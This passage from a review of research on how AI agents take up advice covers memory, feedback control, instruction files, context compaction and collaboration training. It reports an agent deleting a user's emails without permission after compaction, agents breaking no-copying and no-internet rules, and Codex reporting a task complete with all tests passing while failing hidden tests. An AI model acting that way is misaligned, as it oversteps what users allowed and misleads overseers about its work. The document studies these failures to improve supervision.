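Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran a version of the fresh-start test on 32 tasks scored automatically from 0 to 1. They made two copies of a run near its midpoint. One copy continued normally, and the other kept the current solution but lost the agent's history, notes and code comments. They then compared the next version of the solution that each copy produced.

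Memory helped six of the seven models on average, with gains from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi K2.7 Code lost 0.013 on average, but it did better with its memory on 17 tasks and worse on 10.

In some runs, though, memory did keep the agent committed to its earlier choices. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried the stronger algorithm once and dropped it because it was slow. The copy with this memory stayed with a weaker method, while the copy without it tried the stronger algorithm again, got it right and overtook the other. On a sorting task, by contrast, GPT-5.5 without its memory went back to a method it had already found to be poor.

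Regularly wiping an agent's memory would therefore probably do more harm than good on tasks like these. A supervisor might do better to ask which approaches the agent abandoned after one test and have it retry the most promising. The experiment measured only the next version, so it can't show whether a fresh agent would have found a better direction over several days.

### Recovering from a bad result

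*Beyond Final Scores* also measures what it calls feedback control: whether an agent keeps its best result and recovers after a change makes things worse. The measure has two parts:

- Retention is the final score divided by the highest score in the run.
- Recovery is the share of a lost score that the agent regains, divided by the number of rounds this takes, with a penalty for extra trials between rounds.

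If the score never drops, feedback control equals retention. Otherwise it is the average of retention and mean recovery. For example, an agent that reaches 0.80, drops to 0.60, climbs to 0.75 two rounds later and then stops has a retention of 0.94. It regained three quarters of the loss in two rounds, so its recovery is 0.375 and its feedback control is 0.66.

The seven models averaged between 0.772 and 0.928 over three attempts at each of 36 tasks. The parts of the measure are more informative than the total:

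| Model | Share of best score kept | Rounds in which the score fell | Recovery | Scored rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.1% | 8.4% | 71.1% | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.8% | 6.7% | 70.3% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.9% | 13.4% | 61.4% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 6.9% | 32.3% | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 93.2% | 7.7% | 52.9% | 5.2 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 96.2% | 5.2% | 52.0% | 5.4 |
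| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.4% | 7.0% | 54.2% | 4.9 |

Opus and Gemini both scored 0.920 for feedback control, but Gemini was much worse at recovering from setbacks and had few rounds in which anything could go wrong. LongCat scored highest for feedback control but ranked sixth of seven for the quality of its results. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score well in a short run without showing that it can recover.

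The measure also shows little about how an agent responds to criticism of its whole plan. An agent can score well by keeping its marks from falling, even if it never looks for a better approach. The formula would give both agents in the shadow evaluations a perfect 1 on the AI reviewers' marks, because those marks never fell.

Agents' feedback control was weakest in model development, at 0.743, compared with 0.924 in programming graphics processors. In one model development task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to choose training data. An early attempt scored 0.52 on 50 test questions, against 0.48 for the untrained model. The standard error was about 0.07, so the difference could easily have been chance, but the agent spent six rounds trying to match or beat 0.52. Prolific's agent had chased a lucky score in a similar way. The feedback itself was misleading, and a supervisor could have helped by asking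 for a larger test.

### Did the scaffold cause the failures?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) summarised the shadow evaluations for a wider audience in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. One reader objected that budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough depend on the scaffold as well as the model. The OpenClaw bug strengthens this objection, since the agent lost some of its accumulated context with every reset.

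Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. Unlike the original agent, it found a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with only a few hundred dollars of that left for writing the paper.

This is good evidence that OpenClaw alone didn't cause the failures. It doesn't rule out causes that the two set-ups shared, such as their nearly identical instructions. The original agents had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that they had found no answer. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this requirement may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative result.

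A GPT-5 agent showed similar weaknesses in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), which gave it the problems from five published papers without the papers' methods. The paper reports that the agent was impatient and placed too much confidence in weak hypotheses. It also reports that Claude Code and Codex both showed a similar gap between what they can do and what they do reliably.

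A scaffold designed to interrupt an agent can still help. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Claude Opus 4.8 improved a scaffold over four rounds. One addition prompted the agent, after every five new versions, to consider whether progress had stalled and whether it should try a larger change. On one task, the agent then switched from Python to C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Together, the changes raised average scores by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop them and by 0.06 on similar tasks, but produced no clear gain on other kinds of task. Kirgis and colleagues had less success when they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold after the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on one example, and none seemed to fix the main problems.

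### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Africa noted separately from his review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A preference for their own answers could lower a score, but it can't explain the excess pages or the overlap with the AI reviews.

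The core team's views could also have affected which questions it chose and how it read the logs. Some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team collected predictions from twelve collaborators beforehand and reported where the predictions were too pessimistic. Nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, but the agents completed nearly all the engineering alone.

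All the criticism of the agents' research came from AI reviewers, which is the biggest gap in this evidence about human guidance. The agents might have taken criticism from a person more seriously. Greenblatt's agents made excuses to an AI reviewer but responded well to a human hint, and Lim and colleagues' agent changed method only when the researchers told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent became cautious after a bold idea failed. They believe it would have stayed that way without outside prompting, although they had no unprompted copy for comparison.

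The only human criticism in the shadow evaluations was about the writing. Both agents revised their papers in response, but the experts still gave them only 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. Since the agents accepted the criticism but couldn't fix the writing, a more authoritative reviewer might not have been enough to fix the research either.

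## Why advice fails to change what an agent does, and what training can improve

The agents in the shadow evaluations read their reviews and still continued as before. Advice can also fail for more ordinary reasons. An agent may never read it, misunderstand it, apply it only to the example in the message, lose it later in the run, leave it out when briefing other agents, or give it less weight than a conclusion it has already reached. Advice has to get past all six obstacles, so if it got past each one 90 per cent of the time, it would change the agent's work only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶), which is close to the uptake in the invented check-in example.

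A supervisor who knows at which step the advice failed can do something more useful than repeat it. The signs and checks below are suggestions based on the mechanisms in this section, not results from a study.

| Where advice fails | Sign in the log | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Not read | No command opens the file that contains it | Ask which instructions apply to the current task |
| Misunderstood | The agent starts a full solution at once, with a requirement nobody gave | Ask what it will change before it starts |
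| Applied to one instance | The change affects only the file or case in the message | Ask for a list of other places with the same problem |
| Forgotten | The agent follows the advice, then stops after a compaction | Search the latest summary for the advice |
| Not passed on | The lead agent's work follows the advice but a sub-agent's doesn't | Read the sub-agent's instructions |
| Outweighed by a conclusion | The agent agrees, then runs another version of the same experiment or adds a caveat | Ask what result would make it give up the conclusion |

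### Files that agents don't read and rules they don't follow

Many developers put lasting advice in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold loads at the start of every session. Other documents help only if the agent opens them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents find and follow the rules about AI contributions in open-source projects' documents. For rules about disclosing the use of AI and verifying the work, a general reminder, a quotation of the rule or one round of feedback raised compliance to between 77 and 100 per cent, so the agents could follow these rules when prompted.

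None of the three methods worked well for rules that required the agent to refuse the job or hand it to a person. In a summary of the same study, *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model complied with rules that called for a refusal, even when the exact text was in its prompt. A supervisor who needs an agent to stop should therefore remove one of its permissions instead of relying on a written rule.

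Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked how well agents follow standing instruction files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of such files and 6,541 code changes that agents made while those files applied. A language model turned the instructions into small programs that check whether a change follows them, and these programs gave results for 2,053 instructions. Agents followed 54.4 per cent of these instructions in every relevant change, 8.3 per cent in only some, and 37.3 per cent in none.

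If lapses were random and agents followed every instruction 60 per cent of the time, only about 9 per cent of instructions would be followed every time or never over five changes (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Among instructions with at least five relevant changes, the actual share was 86 per cent. An agent that ignores an instruction the first few times is therefore likely to keep ignoring it, and the supervisor should reword the instruction or turn it into an automatic check.

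Some of this pattern may come from how it was measured. When the researchers reviewed 94 of the checking programs by hand, they found that 27 didn't test the instruction properly, and a faulty check can give the same wrong result every time. They also couldn't check an instruction such as "run the linter", because following it leaves no trace in the finished files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that a standing file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a missed instruction can go unnoticed.

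Wording makes a difference too. Tsuchida and colleagues added one rule to the end of the instruction file in 86 programming tasks. The agent had to put a short marker comment in every Python function it added or changed, and a session counted as compliant only if no function lacked one. They wrote the rule in four ways and ran each version three times per task. These are the shares of compliant sessions:

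| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

All three models did worse with the conditional wording than with the direct instruction, with or without a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent first has to notice that the condition applies. A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never complied. The two open models used a different scaffold from the Claude models, which may partly explain the low figures. Only one sentence was tested for each wording, so a different conditional sentence might have worked better.

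Even in the best result, the agent failed to follow the rule throughout more than a fifth of sessions, though the rule takes seconds to follow. It may have disregarded the rule only rarely. If a session changes five functions and the agent remembers the comment 95 per cent of the time, it will get all five right in only 77 per cent of sessions. Advice that applies to every step of a long run has many chances to fail, so an automatic check is more useful than a reminder.

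### Advice that the agent misreads

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested models on complete instructions split into short messages, with a simulated user revealing at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because melting reduces his gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

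Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90 per cent when the models received the complete instruction at once to 65 per cent when they received it in pieces over a conversation. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. Results in the best conversations fell only a little, and most of the loss came from a wider gap between good and bad conversations about the same task. The models tended to make assumptions about missing information, propose a full solution too early, and keep relying on it after the information arrived.

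These were chat models from 2025 without the tools of a coding agent, which might find such a mistake by running tests. But in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models still did worse when information arrived in stages. The loss was relatively large for database queries and tool commands, and smallest for summaries.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but fail because they misread what the user wants. If so, a supervisor's short remark is risky in the same way as the first message about Jay, because both leave out things that the agent will fill in for itself. A single message that states the old requirements along with the new one leaves the agent less to assume.

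A narrower misreading occurs when the agent mistakes an example for the whole rule. In the checking programs that Voria and colleagues reviewed, the most common fault was that the model had turned an example from the instruction file into a strict requirement. For instance, if the file illustrated a naming convention with one filename, the check accepted only that filename.

This evidence about advice is indirect, because the model was writing a test rather than responding to a supervisor. Researchers could test the effect of advice directly by planting the same mistake in ten files, pointing out one instance, and counting how many the agent corrects. Until someone does this, it is safer for supervisors to state the general rule and say that the example is only an example.

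### Advice that disappears in a summary

An agent can follow advice for hours and then lose it when the scaffold compacts its history. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this with an email inbox in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest which messages to delete, and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user wrote something like "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions.

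The summary kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked it (37 per cent) and in 2 of the other 25 (8 per cent). When the user repeated the restriction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions probably happened because the summary had also changed other things. In one session, it described the job as deleting promotional emails, though the user had only asked for suggestions. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes more generally how a summary, by restating the agent's situation in new words, can change what seems settled and how much caution seems necessary.

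In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in larger models. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules that appeared only in the first message: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries each left out 0.51 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73, even though the scaffold's prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Averaged over the models, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two.

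The losses build up because each summary replaces the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, Claude Code and other widely used agents work this way, so another compaction can only discard more. The agent can still recover anything it wrote to a file. More frequent compaction made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with the largest context windows, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the goal survived and the work was on disk. A supervisor who watches only the score may not notice that the rules have been lost.

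The researchers found agents breaking the rules before the first compaction, so losing the rules doesn't explain why the cheating began. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in its summary.

Summaries also lose some kinds of instruction far more often than others. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat and checked which of 269 user requirements survived the next compaction. About 19 per cent were missing overall:

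| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or change | 36.8% |

If later compactions dropped instructions at the same rates, about 83 per cent of instructions about what to build would survive three compactions, but only 26 per cent of those about how to work. Actual losses may be smaller because real users repeat themselves. This difference still matters for the supervision described earlier, because many of the tips people give are about how to work, such as the reminders to clean up code that Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave his agents.

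A simple fix is to keep the constraints in a list outside the summary. Wang and colleagues added a component that collects them and attaches the list to each new summary. This kept more than 90 per cent of constraints, compared with an average of 17 per cent for the ordinary methods they tested. Their baseline is much lower than in the SWE-chat sessions, probably because they mostly used smaller models and inserted each constraint once, at the start of a long, unrelated history. A supervisor can get some of the same benefit by having the agent write advice into a file that the scaffold reloads after every compaction.

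### Advice that other agents never receive

A sub-agent starts with its own context and depends on the lead agent's instructions. Those instructions are a kind of summary, so they may also favour what to build over how to work. If they lost advice about how to work as often as the SWE-chat summaries did, and independently for each sub-agent, all sub-agents in a group of four would receive it only about 17 per cent of the time (0.641⁴).

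That figure is only a guess, because Salle and colleagues left sub-agents to future work and the other experiments in this section don't measure the handover either. The marker comment that Tsuchida and colleagues used would make a good test. A researcher could give the rule to a lead agent halfway through a run and count how many of each sub-agent's functions carry the marker. Comparing the results with a second group, in which every agent loads the rule from a file, would show how much of the loss comes from the lead agent's instructions.

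### Advice that loses to an earlier conclusion

An agent may understand advice and still have it in context, yet keep its original answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. When a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in context.

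The researchers tested the models on nine sets of questions, including competition mathematics, general knowledge and science. Every model fell short of its target, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the valid feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. After ten attempts, even the best models were 15 to 25 per cent below the target on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam and 3 to 8 per cent below it on a set of hard science questions.

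Detailed explanations raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the mathematics exam to 73.3 per cent, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But poor feedback explains only a minority of the remaining errors. Another model classified the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong and attributed between 63 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the question set, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with 96 per cent of its classifications.

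Jiang and colleagues call these failures "resistance", which may be too strong a term for some of them. The feedback hid the final answer, so a model could follow the explanation and still be unable to finish the calculation. That seems likely for an unfamiliar form of multiplication, on which no model exceeded 20 per cent. It does not explain the multiple-choice results well, because a model told that its answer is wrong can pick another option, yet models often returned to the same one or two choices.

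The researchers tested several possible causes, but models were no more likely to get stuck when they had been more confident at first, when the subject was more familiar or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Accuracy did improve, though not to the target, when the researchers had the model produce 25 answers, removed those it had already tried and picked one of the rest at random. A supervisor can do something similar by ruling out everything the agent has tried, much as Prolific's researcher did before the model proposed LoRA.

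All these models are now old, and a question with a short answer is very different from a week of research. A long run may make the problem worse, since an agent builds code and plans around its first conclusion and then treats that conclusion as established in its own summaries. But an agent can also run an experiment that contradicts its conclusion, which Jiang and colleagues' models couldn't do.

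### Does training on solo tasks cause the problem?

One possible cause is how developers train these models. In the usual method, as Li and colleagues describe it, the model gets a complete task, works alone and earns a reward if an automatic check accepts the result. Nobody corrects it partway through, so it could become very good at solving problems but get almost no practice in changing its approach in response to advice.

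The most direct support comes from *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), which calls models trained by reinforcement learning on single answers "effective solvers but poor revisers". One such model was told only to try again. On nearly 70 per cent of the questions it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. A model without this training was more likely to revise its answer. However, "try again" contains no advice, so the result is clearer evidence of a lack of variety than of a failure to use information.

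Li and colleagues' own results are mixed. They trained two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on solo programming tasks and then tested both in conversations with a simulated user. The larger model's success rate on software tasks fell from 34.9 to 27.1 per cent, as the hypothesis predicts, but the smaller model's rose from 6.0 to 17.0 per cent. Solo training also raised the smaller model's score from 23.0 to 36.7 per cent on programming problems whose requirements arrived over several messages, but hardly changed its score on the same problems given in a single message.

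Solo training therefore doesn't always damage a model's ability to use later information, and may even improve it. There is better support for the weaker claim that models need practice in conversation to use it fully, because further training with simulated users improved results on problems presented in stages. But the evidence comes from small models, and the companies behind the strongest agents don't publish enough about their training to show whether those models lack such practice.

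Solo training also can't be the whole explanation. A model can't act on a file it never opened, and a scaffold that discards the original instructions will cause losses however the model was trained. Training may still contribute, though. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, whereas constraints are needed "only to continue correctly". They report that the company Cursor already includes summaries in its coding model's reinforcement learning. If the reward ignores how the agent worked, this kind of training could teach a model to write summaries that help it finish without teaching it to keep the rules.

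### Agents that follow advice too readily

More obedience can make an agent perform worse. Wrong suggestions lowered the success of nearly every model in the XYEval tests described earlier, and the Pando agent lost 4.5 hours because of one vague nudge. A standing file of rules can cause similar problems, even when each rule is sensible on its own.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents the same 278-word file of rules. One rule told them to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for such keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. It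 passed every test with a neutral file of the same length, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drop.

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but it failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests passed because it had written them for a requirement the task didn't contain. A supervisor who read only the report would have had no reason to worry. The 11 steps came from four small projects, and later steps built on earlier ones, so the 11 steps may reflect only a few separate decisions. The hidden tests also follow Dhuri's view of which rule should take priority.

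Conversation can also push a model away from a correct judgment. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) tested models on medical questions while a user suggested answers one at a time. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points compared with seeing all the options at once. But the rate at which it stuck to a decision not to choose an answer fell by 29.5 points when the user suggested wrong ones.

This result is worrying for research, where the right conclusion is often that the data are inconclusive. An agent might defend a definite result against good criticism but abandon a justified "we can't tell" because its supervisor hopes for something more exciting. Supervisors can reduce this risk by giving a reason for each suggestion and asking the agent to test the suggestion before adopting it. Training should aim to produce agents that can tell good advice from bad, so researchers need to measure how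 agents respond to both.

### Practice with simulated people

The third part of *Aligning Autoresearch* describes AutoInteract, a method for giving models practice in conversation without employing people. Li and colleagues turn programming tasks into dialogues with a simulated user, then train a model on them with reinforcement learning.

The simulated user is a language model, Kimi K2.6, with two sets of instructions. The first describes how developers generally react to an agent's work. The researchers developed it by showing the simulator real SWE-chat conversations up to some point and having it predict the user's next message. A judge compared each prediction with what the person had written, including its intent, length and level of detail. An automatic procedure then used the judge's comments to revise this set of instructions.

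The second set is a profile of one kind of user. The researchers built profiles from real users' histories, covering their expertise, vagueness, wordiness, and how often they push back or change their requirements. They then generated more profiles with different surface details but kept only combinations of traits found in real users.

The method then builds a training dialogue in four steps:

1. It picks a programming task that already has a correct solution and automatic tests, along with a user profile and a plan for the conversation.
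2. The simulated user reveals the task over several messages. It may clarify a requirement, add a new one or report a case in which the program fails. It can see the solution and tests but must not give them away.
3. The model about to be trained and a stronger model each answer the final message three times. The dialogue qualifies only if the first model scores at most 40 per cent and the stronger one at least 70 per cent.
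4. Other checks look for leaked answers and unrealistic behaviour. If a dialogue fails, the method revises the conversation up to five times but leaves the task itself unchanged.

During training, the model reads the whole dialogue and writes only the last reply. For self-contained problems, the reward is the share of tests its program passes. For repairs to an existing program, it is the share of previously failing tests that now pass, or zero if the repair breaks a test that passed before. The researchers don't reward politeness or apparent cooperation, so the model gets no reward for just agreeing with the user.

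They compared the result with the original model and with one that had reinforcement learning on the same source tasks, each presented in a single message. The models have 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The table gives success rates:

| Test and model | Original model | Trained on solo tasks | Trained with simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems, 4B | 36.8% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
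| Competition problems, 27B | 60.9% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Same problems over several messages, 4B | 23.0% | 36.7% | 43.2% |
| Same problems over several messages, 27B | 37.2% | 38.0% | 50.6% |
| Software tasks with a user, 4B | 6.0% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Software tasks with a user, 27B | 34.9% | 27.1% | 38.5% |

The clearest gain was on problems given over several messages. The larger model's score on these rose by 13.4 points, and its score on the ordinary version did not fall. Training narrowed the gap between the two versions from 23.7 points to 10.2. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to use information that arrives late, not just to program better.

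### Would it work with real people?

The test on competition problems favours the method because Li and colleagues built the staged versions from the same conversation patterns they used for training, so the model had practised with very similar users. The software tasks, from a benchmark called SWE-Together, come closer to real work because its makers reconstructed them from actual sessions between developers and agents. In both tests, though, another model plays the user, so none of the results involve a real person.

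The gains on this more realistic test are also less certain. The researchers ran each of its 109 tasks twice, so the larger model's improvement from 34.9 to 38.5 per cent amounts to about eight more successful runs out of 218. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so chance could easily explain the improvement. The smaller model's gain over its original version is far too large to be explained by chance, but its lead over solo training is again only 3.6 points.

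A further experiment raises a more basic doubt about whether practice in conversation helps in real sessions. The researchers removed the dialogue from the smaller model's training but kept everything else, presenting each task in a single message. The model's score on the staged competition problems, which resembled the training, dropped from 43.2 to 29.2 per cent. On SWE-Together, which is based on real sessions, the average of three measures of success barely changed, from 16.0 to 15.9.

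Li and colleagues say that the interaction also takes less effort from the user, but their figures support this only in part. They score effort as one point for each correction a simulated user makes and a fifth of a point for each lesser nudge. AutoInteract training raised this score above the original model's, from 2.91 to 3.44 per task for the larger model and from 3.78 to 6.58 for the smaller one. The smaller model's score was slightly higher, at 6.73, after solo training. A higher score isn't necessarily bad, since a low one may mean that the user gave up early on an agent that was getting nowhere.

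The simulated users also differ from a busy supervisor in that they know the solution. Their requests always lead towards a program that passes the tests, so the model has no reason to learn when to doubt them. This kind of training could make over-compliance worse, and none of the reported results measure that. The researchers could add users who sometimes confidently suggest something wrong, while the tests still reward the correct program.

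The dialogues also end with the rewarded reply, so the model practises responding to the latest message in a conversation it can still see in full. It doesn't practise following a remark from yesterday after three compactions, or passing that remark on to a sub-agent. A trial with real developers would need tasks long enough to include both. The developers should not know whether they are working with the original or the trained model, and the researchers should record how long the agent follows each piece of advice as well as whether the final tests pass.

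### Other ways to train for collaboration

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) use a model as its own teacher. One copy sees the complete task in a single message, and another gets the same information over several turns. Training makes the second copy respond more like the first. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. This method directly targets the problem that Laban and colleagues measured and doesn't need a stronger model. But a teacher that already has all the information can't show the other copy how to respond when a person questions a plan that both copies would have chosen.

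*MulFeRL* (2026) is closer to what the agents in the shadow evaluations needed. When a group of attempts at a problem fails, the model receives written feedback and tries again, and training rewards correct answers on the new attempts. The model practises acting on criticism of its own work, but only on problems where an automatic check can recognise the right answer, so the method doesn't obviously extend to choosing a better research question.

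Li and colleagues describe CollabLLM as judging a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and estimating the reply's long-term value. A clarifying question can therefore be rewarded even though it doesn't immediately solve anything, whereas AutoInteract trains only the final answer. CollabLLM's approach seems better suited to misunderstandings, which a single question can often prevent, but it depends even more on how realistic the simulated user is.

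AutoInteract and MulFeRL reward a model for a correct result. A model can therefore earn the full reward while ignoring advice about how to work, such as an instruction to leave certain files alone, as long as the result is correct. This is also the kind of advice that summaries most often omit. To train agents to follow such advice, researchers would have to make the reward depend on the agent's conduct during the run as well, for example by checking whether the forbidden files have changed.
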